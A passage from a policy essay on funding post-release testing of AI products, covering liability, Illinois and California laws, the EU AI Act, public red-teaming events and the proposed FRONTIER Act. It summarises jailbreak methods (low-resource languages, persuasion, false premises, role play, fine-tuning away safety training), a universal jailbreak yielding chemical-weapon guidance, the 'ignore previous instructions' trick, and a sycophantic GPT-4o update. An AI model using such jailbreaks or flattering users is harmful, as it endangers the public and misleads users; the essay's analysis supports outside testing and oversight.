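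Companies also cannot pay more than they have, which the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk each year of causing $100 billion in damage. It causes an expected $1 billion in harm a year but can expect to pay at most $100 million. Liability therefore gives the weakest incentive to prevent the worst disasters, unless insurers or governments require the company to cover the rest.

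Liability can discourage a company from looking for flaws. Under negligence law, victims have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and a record of known flaws it didn't fix would help them do that. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence".

Suppose a chatbot has a 50% chance of containing a flaw that would cause $20 million of harm. A $1 million test would reveal it, and repair would cost $8 million. Suppose also that victims win 10% of the time if the company has no record of the flaw, and 60% of the time if it knew and did nothing.

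- If the company doesn't test, its expected cost is 0.5 × 0.1 × $20 million = $1 million.
- If it tests, it will repair any flaw it finds, because leaving it would cost an expected $12 million in damages. Its expected cost is $1 million + 0.5 × $8 million = $5 million.

The company saves $4 million by not looking for problems, but this leaves society worse off overall because it causes $10 million of expected harm.

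Courts can reduce this temptation by treating failure to test as negligence in itself. If victims won 60% of the time with or without a record, not testing would cost the company an expected $6 million, more than testing would cost. Strict liability, under which the company pays for harm however careful it was, would raise the cost of not testing to $10 million if victims could still trace the harm.

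It is hard to tell whether companies reason like this. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that fear of liability may explain such silence, but a poorly staffed inbox would produce the same result.

A duty to fund testing complements liability. The duty prevents the developer from choosing not to look for problems, and the test records give victims evidence. Liability gives the developer a reason to fix the problems testers find, which a funding duty alone does not.

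### The dispute over Illinois SB 3444

In 2026 Illinois considered moving in the opposite direction. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham filed as SB 3444 on 4 February, would have protected developers of the most expensive models from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model itself that would be a crime if a person did it. The clinic break-in and most harms to chatbot users would not have qualified.

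The bill gave this protection only to a developer that had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The protocol had to describe how the developer would monitor any model it deployed itself. But the developer only needed to have followed the protocol "prior to the release" of the model. As I read it, a company could have let its monitoring lapse afterwards and kept its protection, as long as the lapse wasn't reckless. It could also skip both documents for a new model if it foresaw no material difference from one it had already evaluated.

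The bill might also have given developers more reason to avoid learning about flaws in their products. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, so a record of flaws the developer knew about would have been among the best ways for victims to defeat the bill's protection.

Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that OpenAI testified in support of the bill and Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities typically does not depend on the company's state of mind. In a poll by Secure AI, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, 90% of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026). The question, as Secure AI's policy director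 described it, did not mention the conditions attached, so the result is weak evidence of what people thought of this bill.

OpenAI changed its position in May. According to *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), OpenAI representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that the company did not support the liability protection, had been silent on it and had backed the bill for other reasons. That explanation is weak, because the protection is the first thing in the bill's official summary.

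The Senate extended the committee deadline three times. On 22 May it sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee without a recorded committee vote (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). BillTrack50 (2026), a state legislation tracker, also lists this as the bill's last action.

Illinois instead enacted SB 315, with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic. NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July and warned against letting a few actors "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people". The largest developers must undergo an outside audit every year. The audits test whether a company has kept to its own published standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), so a company could make them easier to pass by promising less.

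CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that the law takes effect in 2028 and that only the attorney general can enforce its penalties of up to $3 million per violation. The law gives private citizens no new right to sue, so the clinic would still have to rely on existing law and whatever evidence it could get from the developer.

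## Can unpaid users and volunteers do the work?

Unpaid testers can do part of the work. They include users who post failures online, researchers who test without an invitation, and volunteers at public red-teaming events. They find flaws that a developer's staff miss, but nobody can make them test again after the next update or make the developer fix what they report.

### Users who post failures online

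Anyone with an account can find problems in an AI product, and most of the people who do are not trying to test it. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update after users complained in public, though it had internal signals as well. It is harder to get anyone to act on a single wrong answer. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a false statement by its customer-service chatbot, but the customer had to bring a legal claim first.

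Public complaints do put pressure on companies. Gillespie and colleagues at Microsoft Research think user complaints and critical press coverage have driven AI red-teaming, much as they drove social media platforms to hire content moderators. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, also credit users' posts with helping to turn AI safety into a public concern. But a screenshot may not show which version of the model produced the reply, or what the user typed earlier, so the developer may be unable to reproduce the flaw. People also post the replies that surprise them most, so their posts are poor evidence of how common a flaw is.

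### Researchers who test without an invitation

These testers are mostly academics and security specialists who use the public product or the API. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that they had found many flaws by March 2024. Some got past safeguards by writing in languages with little training data, and others by using ordinary persuasion techniques. Others removed a model's safety training through the developer's own fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples, and the developer could not detect it.

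It is often unclear whom these researchers should tell about a flaw. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, had shown that attackers could extract personal information from a model's training data and steal parts of a commercial model. At a workshop in October 2024, he said that testers of ordinary software have rules about whom to tell and when, but that when he found a flaw in an AI model, he wrote a paper and put it online. Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton blog, reports his example of a flaw in a model's API, which affects the developer and every deployer that uses the API. A private report to the right company can also fail, as Barton-Cooper's to SpaceXAI did.

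### DEF CON, August 2023

In 2023, AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence ran a public red-teaming event with White House support at DEF CON, an annual hacking conference in Las Vegas. Eight developers supplied models, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI.

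*Generative Red Team Challenge*, by the event's organisers, reports 2,244 participants over two and a half days, including 220 students whom SeedAI flew in from 18 states. Participants chose among 21 tasks and submitted a conversation for grading when they thought they had succeeded. They held 17,469 conversations and submitted 6,384, of which the graders accepted 2,702, or 42%. (The organisers give 45.39%, which doesn't match their counts.) The top three scorers each won a graphics card worth $4,500.

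The most popular task, with 2,350 conversations, was to make a model reveal a hidden credit card number. More than half of the submissions succeeded on that task and a similar one about access to a company's network, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*, which also gives success rates for other tasks from the organisers' 2024 report:

| What the model had to do | Conversations | Submissions judged successful |
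|---|---|---|
| Get a calculation wrong | 1,668 | 76% |
| Describe an invented place as real | 1,069 | 61% |
| Call one group of people less valuable than another | 773 | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |
| Invent or misstate a US law | 435 | 45% |
| Treat majority and minority groups inconsistently | 191 | 40% |

Participants did best when they started from a false premise. One asked how Qatar being the biggest iron producer affected the world economy, and the chatbot described Qatar's large reserves of high-quality ore, though Qatar is not a significant producer. Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, a well-known trick, failed in all 580 attempts. ITPro Today reports that models mostly resisted familiar role-play scripts, such as pretending to be a kindly grandmother, but the report's summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village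 Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), lists role play and story-writing among the most successful strategies. Perhaps the models had learned to refuse only the best-known scripts. Michigan Public (2023) reported that one participant got detailed advice on the surveillance task, including following someone with Apple AirTags.

Rumman Chowdhury, who ran Humane Intelligence and co-wrote the report, thought the results meant that companies should perhaps worry less about elaborate hacks and more about chatbots that confirm users' misconceptions. OpenAI had supplied a model for the event, but it had no specific test for sycophancy when it released the faulty GPT-4o update a year after the report. Agreeing with a false claim about iron differs from flattering someone in distress, but the two flaws are similar enough that the volunteers' finding should have prompted a test.

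Outsiders can't check whether any developer fixed what the volunteers found, because the published conversations don't show which company's model produced them. The models also weren't equivalent, since some developers supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied whole systems with extra layers of protection. Employees of Cohere and Google helped write the report, and the organisers sent it to their partners, including companies, for review before publication. The report describes its analysis as independent, but using unpaid testers doesn't make a study independent if the developers help to write it up.

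The event was also small compared with ordinary use. Participants and models exchanged 164,208 messages, including about 82,000 prompts, or roughly 10,000 per model if divided equally. That is too few to find very rare failures by chance, and volunteers didn't necessarily choose the most useful tests. A task about harmful replies in languages other than English drew only 414 conversations, and one about false information on citizens' rights drew 275.

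### Later public exercises

At DEF CON 2024, 495 participants tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The organisers asked for more than one-off prompts that produce bad output, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024). Participants had to show that OLMo's documentation needed to tell the public more about the model's purpose, capabilities and hazards. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that a panel of the developer's safety staff ruled on changes to the documentation and paid cash for successful reports. The developer had agreed beforehand to consider the findings, and outsiders could see the result.

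That autumn NIST took part in an online exercise open to any adult resident of the United States. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled to test three language models. Participants tried to get harmful advice from a meal planner, factual errors from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film and television guide. These scenarios are closer to the products deployers build than most of the DEF CON tasks were.

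The UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, held a much larger public exercise from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants tried to make 22 anonymous AI agents, which can use other software to carry out tasks as well as answer questions, perform 44 kinds of harmful behaviour. They made 1.8 million attempts and succeeded 62,000 times, or about 3.4% of the time, according to Gray Swan (2025). That is about 82,000 attempts per model, eight times the number of prompts per model at DEF CON. The organisers awarded $171,800 in prizes, so some participants were paid. Because the models were anonymous during the contest, participants couldn't tell whose product they had broken or press that company to fix it.

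### Bans and lawsuits

A public event gives its participants permission to attack the models, but uninvited researchers must agree to follow a company's usage policy when they open an account, and that policy forbids many kinds of request. In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney prohibited much of the research they considered useful, including jailbreaking. Companies could close a researcher's account without giving a reason, and could in principle sue.

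Account bans are better documented than lawsuits. Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers cannot check most of these reports. They do name the artist Reid Southen, who found that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning and changed its terms to threaten suspension or legal action over such research. Researchers suspended this way can lose hundreds of dollars in fees.

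The legal threat in the United States comes mainly from two laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who get around technical protections on copyrighted works. How the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to attacks on AI models is complicated. But when the New York Times sued OpenAI, the company argued for dismissal partly by alleging that the newspaper's probing of its model amounted to hacking, which would worry researchers planning similar tests.

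Fear of a ban can affect research even if bans are rare. Longpre and colleagues report from informal discussions that researchers chose milder topics, delayed publication or shared results only with close contacts. They admit the sample is imperfect. It could understate the effect because it leaves out people who were too worried to start, or overstate it because it comes from researchers who were campaigning for a change.

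### The safe-harbour proposal

The 2024 proposal calls for two commitments from companies. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue anyone who researches in good faith and follows its disclosure policy. It treats the testing as authorised and waives any terms that forbid it. If somebody else sues the researcher, the company says publicly that the research was in good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, the company makes reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and offers an appeal and reinstatement if it does penalise them.

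In return, researchers must report flaws promptly, avoid harming users or touching other people's data, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Longpre and colleagues' most important condition is that the company must not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this in their existing policies, which protected only traditional security research.

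The obvious objection is that criminals could claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what a person did, so a criminal would not qualify once their conduct was reviewed. That is a good answer for lawsuits, which happen after the conduct, but it is less convincing for account bans. A researcher and a terrorist may send the same request for weapon instructions, and a later investigation cannot undo their release.

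They suggest that universities or non-profits could vet researchers in advance, using access keys that let the company trace any misuse to the organisation responsible. Vetting deals with most of the danger, but it would exclude ordinary users who find a flaw by accident. Their alternative is an independent appeal after a ban, which keeps access open to everyone but leaves the researcher locked out until the appeal is decided. It would be sensible to use vetting for tests that could produce dangerous instructions and appeals for everything else.

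A company's promise also cannot protect anyone from criminal prosecution, for example for generating illegal images. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would not charge people for good-faith security research, but Ilona Cohen, the chief legal and policy officer of the bug bounty platform HackerOne, points out that the policy does not necessarily cover all AI research.

OpenAI adopted part of the proposal after reading an early draft, extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope still somewhat ambiguous. Under its terms, as described in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026), Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities but asks them to coordinate the timing with the company. This support for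 publication doesn't include a promise to leave alone the accounts of people who test for harmful replies.

In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can choose to adopt. It includes most of the legal half of the 2024 proposal. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith research as authorised, not to sue, to grant limited exemptions from their terms, and to support researchers who face claims from third parties. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* also covers attempts to bypass safety measures. Neither CyberScoop nor Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026) names a company that has adopted the safe harbour. A company's promise applies only to systems it owns or controls, so a bank whose assistant runs on another developer's model could not authorise attacks on that model through the assistant.

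### "In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough"

In 2025 Longpre and co-authors from universities, the security industry, AI companies and civil society made a broader case for outside testing. Longpre estimates that general-purpose AI systems reach about a billion people in tens or hundreds of languages, and that internal teams probably lack fluent speakers of many of them. The products can also fail in too many ways for one company's staff to cover. He praises the companies' own testers and wants outsiders to complement them.

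He then compares AI flaws with ordinary security flaws. Someone who finds a way to break into a company's software often has legal protection, a place to report the problem and a chance of a reward. Google paid about $12 million in such rewards in one year. Someone who finds that a chatbot gives dangerous advice usually has none of these. So people say nothing, email one company, or post the flaw on social media before anyone else does. If the same jailbreak works on several companies' models, emailing one company leaves the others exposed. Longpre and his co-authors propose a standard report that would go to every company able to help, including those that build products on the models.

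Longpre says that AI flaws outside traditional security have no safe harbour, a slight exaggeration given OpenAI's change in 2024. His main argument for outside testing holds up well, because a developer cannot hire every kind of person who uses its product, but it doesn't show that the testing should be unpaid. He counts the lack of rewards among the faults of the present system.

### Is this unpaid labour for profitable companies?

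Gillespie and colleagues compare red-teaming with content moderation, where social media companies long hid the workers and the psychological harm they suffered. They point out that developers sometimes reward outside experts with reputation, API credits or job prospects instead of money. Their essay isn't based on an empirical study, so it cannot show how many red-teamers work unpaid or how many suffer harm.

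The objection has little force against DEF CON, where about 2,500 people queued to get in on the first day, most of the tasks were fairly mild, and anyone could leave. Singh and colleagues, who interviewed 26 people and observed three public events, found that such events teach the public how these systems fail, so volunteers benefit from them. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that an employee may find it harder than a volunteer does to refuse a distressing assignment.

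The objection is much stronger for work that nobody would do for fun. Checking whether a chatbot encourages suicide means writing and reading conversations about suicide for hours, and doing it again for each update that is tested. Volunteers who do this at home have no employer who must limit their hours or pay for counselling. Asking people from marginalised groups to find insults aimed at them raises a similar problem, because the company can end up using their experience without paying for it.

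Volunteers also cover languages unevenly. The University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024) on a Singapore exercise notes that most red-teaming is Western-focused. Organisers have to make a deliberate effort to change this. Singapore's government and Humane Intelligence ran the exercise across nine countries and their languages, and the results provided data for building new tests. *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* (Aroyo and Smith-Loud, 2024) describes a round of image-generator tests with communities in Sub-Saharan Africa, intended to find problems that standard tests may overlook. In both cases an institution recruited the testers.

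### Would payment weaken what volunteers do well?

Paying volunteers could make them less independent, less varied and less free to publish. A tester who wants to be hired again may hold back criticism, a company may recruit only people like its own staff, and a contract may include a non-disclosure agreement.

There seems to be no direct study of what happens when AI red-teamers start being paid, but research on other volunteers gives some reason for caution. *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports an experiment in which Israeli school pupils collected donations for charity. Pupils who received 1% of what they raised collected less than those who received nothing. Those who received 10% collected more than the 1% group but slightly less than the unpaid group. The result may not carry over, because charity collectors may care more about their cause than red-teamers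 do, but it suggests that a token payment could be worse than none.

The public exercises suggest prizes and wide participation can go together. At DEF CON 2023, the three winners contributed only 58 of the 2,702 accepted submissions, so almost all the successes came from people who won nothing, though some of them must have been trying to win. Gray Swan's prizes came to about $2.80 per successful attack, and the contest still drew 1.8 million attempts. It also ran online for a month and tested different things from DEF CON, so the prizes can't explain all of the difference in scale. Neither event shows whether the same people would have taken part without a prize.

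Testers' independence and freedom to publish depend more on who pays them, and on what terms, than on whether they are paid. The New York Times paid Kevin Roose while he tested Bing, and he could publish because his employer wasn't Microsoft. An unpaid researcher who needs a developer's permission to keep an account may be less free to publish than Roose was.

Payment also lets an organiser decide what gets tested and when. Volunteers test what interests them, which is useful for finding unexpected problems but much less useful for routine checks. A company that needs to check, after every update, how its chatbot answers suicidal users in Yoruba will probably have to pay someone to do it.

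## What should governments do, and what does the law already require?

Unpaid testers choose what to test, and they cannot make a company act on what they find. Governments have more power. They can test AI products themselves, order companies to arrange testing, or collect and compare companies' records. So far they have tested models mainly before release and have left most testing and monitoring after release to the companies.

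### What government testers can do

Developers don't pay government testers, so the testers can report an embarrassing flaw without losing a client. But they may still need the developer to give them access to its models. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads tests of early models from Google, Microsoft and xAI because those companies agreed to share them, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. A company that dislikes the results could refuse to share its next model.

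Governments also have classified knowledge that some tests require. A tester judging whether a chatbot's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon has to know which details matter, and many of those details are secret. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that it had worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, on a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic was already using it on live conversations. Private testers without security clearance would have struggled to write the test cases.

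A government can also test several companies' products at once. The UK AI Security Institute's contest with Gray Swan tested 22 AI agents against the same 44 kinds of attack. A developer could not easily arrange the same tests for its competitors' products.

### Connecting the records

Comparison matters even more for monitoring, because cloud hosts, application providers and victims each hold a different part of the evidence. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, sort the evidence into three kinds:

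- **Integration.** Which applications and industries use which models.
- **Use.** What people do with an application.
- **Impacts and incidents.** Harms, near-misses and wider effects on society.

They want governments to connect the three, because each is hard to interpret alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that in one year a regulator receives 200 reports of dangerous medical advice from chatbot A, which has 500 million medical conversations, and 50 from chatbot B, which has 20 million. A has more reports, but B's rate is about six times as high, at 2.5 reports per million conversations compared with 0.4. The regulator can't work this out unless the companies tell it how many medical conversations their chatbots have.

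Stein and colleagues give the example of recruiters who screen CVs with AI. Records of use might show that many employers rely on the same few systems, so one biased system could affect applicants across a whole industry. No single employer would see this, and a red-teamer who found the bias would not know how widely the system was used.

They suggest collecting the records first from public sources and voluntary requests. Both are quick, but voluntary requests attract the companies that are already cooperative. Binding requests cover everyone but usually need a law. The UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, which they cite, lets the Office for National Statistics compel businesses to answer surveys. A government could begin by asking for the number of users, use by industry and region, and minutes of downtime.

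The proposal has drawbacks. People type private things into chatbots, so a government that wants records of use needs consent or strong anonymisation. Figures on where AI is spreading could help a company's competitors, and criminals could learn from detailed incident reports which methods work.

The evidence that government monitoring of AI products would work comes from other industries. The US Food and Drug Administration links doctors' reports to data on whole populations, then adds warnings to drugs or withdraws them. Transport safety boards have cut deaths sharply, but only in high-income countries, which suggests that investigating accidents helps most where a government can act on the findings. But a drug's formula stays the same between reports, whereas a developer may have replaced an AI model by the time an agency has counted the complaints about it. The comparison is therefore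 weaker for flaws that come and go with updates than for slow effects such as overreliance on one model.

Stein and colleagues ask who should pay for testing and monitoring AI products after release, but don't settle the question. They warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives, and that independent monitors need money and access.

### Why governments can't do all the testing

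The usual objection is that governments lack the staff, but how many people they need depends on what they test. Suppose six developers each make five major updates a year, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and a team needs 20 business days to examine each one, the figure in the AEF-1 standard. That is 600 days of work a year, which three teams working 250 days each could do. But if 1,000 deployers each need one test of the same length for their own product, those tests would take 20,000 days, or 80 teams. So a public body could plausibly test the main shared models, but not everything that companies build on them.

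Even three good teams may be hard to hire. NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) quotes Anthropic's comment that red-teaming talent "currently resides within private AI labs". Other commenters complained of too little money, computing power and access to data.

A bigger problem is that government testing can be too slow. OpenAI noticed and reversed the sycophantic GPT-4o update in about five days, when a government team on a 20-day schedule would have been only a quarter of the way through its work.

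Government testing of AI can also change with the president. Donald Trump scrapped a Biden-era order on AI oversight on his first day back in office, according to NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release*. In June 2026 he signed his own order, which lets companies volunteer their strongest models for government inspection up to 30 days before launch. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that he had shelved the order less than two weeks earlier and that the first draft set the period at 90 days. The order's central provision covers models before release, so the order does little for products already in use.

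Testing can also be independent of the company without being open to the public. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in August the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting models. If only the government and the companies know the criteria, outsiders can't tell a strict test from a lenient one. A government may also want the industry to grow. CNBC (2026) reports that Trump is unwilling to impede an industry that is driving the economy and the stock market.

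Finally, if the state does the testing, taxpayers pay for it unless the state recovers the cost through fees, whereas the argument for charging developers is that the company should pay. This matters less for resources that every company can use. NTIA favours more federal support for independent auditing and red-teaming, including education, research, datasets, computing power and prizes. It also wants the government to be able to run evaluations itself, as a backstop in case private auditors do poor work.

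It seems about right for government testers to handle comparisons between companies and questions that require secret knowledge, and for developers to pay for the routine checks after each update, which have to happen quickly and often. The government still needs enough skilled staff to notice when those checks are bad.

### Does the European Union require outside testers?

As NPR reports, the EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluators for large developers but does not require them. However, NPR does not mention the code of practice that most of the leading developers have signed.

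Article 55 of the Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Article 55 does not mention outside testers, and Recital 114, an explanatory note at the front of the Act, refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. A company could therefore use its own staff for the testing that Article 55 requires.

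The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that sign its safety chapter commit to having qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to testing by their own staff. They can go without independent evaluators if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if they looked early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one.

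The Code also commits signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model after release, including its most capable version on the market, again unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. This is one of the few provisions anywhere that give outsiders a way to examine a product already on sale. Its obvious weakness is that the company makes the first judgement about whether a model is similarly safe, and it could easily be wrong about an update.

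The EU requires testing and the Code requires outside testers, but a developer can decline to sign the Code and prove its compliance in another way. Meta refused to sign in 2025, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

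Article 72 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The supplier must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. This is full post-deployment monitoring, but the requirement usually doesn't cover ordinary consumer chatbots. Deployers of high-risk systems must also monitor them and tell the supplier about problems, which would help when a deployer, such as a bank, knows more than the developer.

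These duties will have little effect for a while. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

### Illinois, New York and California

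Illinois has the strictest American law. SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires some developers of the most powerful models to hire an independent auditor every year. The rule covers those that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the start date as 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. The 2028 date applies only to the audits, although CBS News reported it for the whole law. The rest takes effect on 1 January 2027, and from then on developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Carahsoft, a software distributor.

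According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor must receive all necessary materials but follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. The auditor only checks whether the company follows its own published framework, so it does not have to attack the model. It could confirm that a company ran every jailbreak test it had promised without trying any jailbreaks itself, and the audit would still be valid. This is also why NPR could report in the autumn, after Illinois had passed its law, that no law requires outside evaluations.

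New York's RAISE Act and SB 53, California's existing law on frontier models, do not require audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Both laws rely on published safety frameworks and incident reports, so they still place some duties on companies after release. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as in Illinois. Neither New York nor Illinois lets private citizens sue under its law, according to Wilson Sonsini.

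In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, which creates an official status for independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405, which sets up a state register of AI auditors. An IVO is a private body that a government licenses, or in California "designates", to check AI companies. By 1 January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for becoming an IVO and the procedures for losing that status.

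SB 813 does not require anyone to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). An IVO may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The IVO must tell the state each year about changes in its funding that affect its independence. The law has no fines for developers, so a company loses nothing directly by ignoring it.

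Earlier drafts gave companies more reason to take part. In one, certification was a defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which the victim could try to disprove. The final law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This is better for victims, since the first version would have affected them much like the failed Illinois liability bill. But it also removes the main reason, apart from reputation, for a developer to pay for an IVO voluntarily.

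Anthropic supported both California bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them, according to CNBC. SB 813 doesn't require either company to hire an IVO, so their support is weak evidence that they would accept compulsory checks. Virginia is studying whether an IVO system is feasible.

### How an independent verification organisation would work

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would make IVOs compulsory for the biggest companies. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors. In September LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in committee.

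The bill has two levels of outside checking. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years, would need an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need an IVO. The IVO's job is broader than the auditor's because it judges both whether the company follows its safety framework and whether that framework is good enough.

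According to the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the process would go like this:

1. An organisation applies to the Commerce Department with a plan that covers its tests, the qualifications of its staff and how it would get companies to fix problems. The department grants a licence if it finds the plan adequate and the organisation independent of the AI industry.
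2. The developer hires a licensed IVO and gives it unredacted records and access to staff and systems.
3. The IVO reports at least every six months. The government and the developer get the report at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes before the government sees it.
4. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether the fixes are adequate.
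5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

Between reports, the IVO would have seven days to file a new one if new information showed that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. A final order would need a written statement of the facts and reasons. That would improve on the suspension of Claude Fable 5, which De Mooy described as lacking published criteria. Breaking an emergency order could bring up to 10 years in prison and civil penalties of up to $10 million, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a summary of the bill.

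The FRONTIER Act fits continuous testing better than an annual audit does, because a new capability or a change to the model can trigger a new report. But it is still a slow way to fix flaws, since the company has up to 21 days after one of these extra reports to send the government its response and the IVO's opinion of that response. OpenAI reversed its GPT-4o update in less than a quarter of that time. IVOs would mainly check that companies can find and fix flaws on their own.

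The main campaigner for this system is Fathom, a policy non-profit that proposed a market of IVOs in June 2025. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators would depend on the big AI companies for revenue and might "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. An IVO that did this would risk losing its licence. The Commerce Department could revoke it if models the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

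Suppose an IVO has six clients that each pay $5 million a year, and one threatens to leave unless it gets a good report. Refusing costs the IVO $5 million. If giving in raises the chance of losing its licence that year by 20 percentage points, it loses an expected 0.2 × $30 million = $6 million, so it should refuse. An IVO with only that one client would lose $5 million by refusing but an expected $1 million by giving in, so it would be tempted to give in. Licensing therefore works better if each IVO has several clients, but probably only a handful of companies are large enough to need one. This seems to be why the bill would require Congress's auditors to report every year on the number of IVOs and their independence.

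Fathom also argues that testing methods would improve faster if IVOs competed under one public standard than if a law fixed one method. That is a good argument, because tests go out of date quickly. But the bill's standard is loose. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and reasonable people could disagree widely about both. Fathom helped draft the bill, so its praise is not independent evidence that the bill would work.

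The bill has other weaknesses:

- **Payment.** For the annual audit, the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The section on IVOs has no such ban and leaves conflicts of interest to later regulations.
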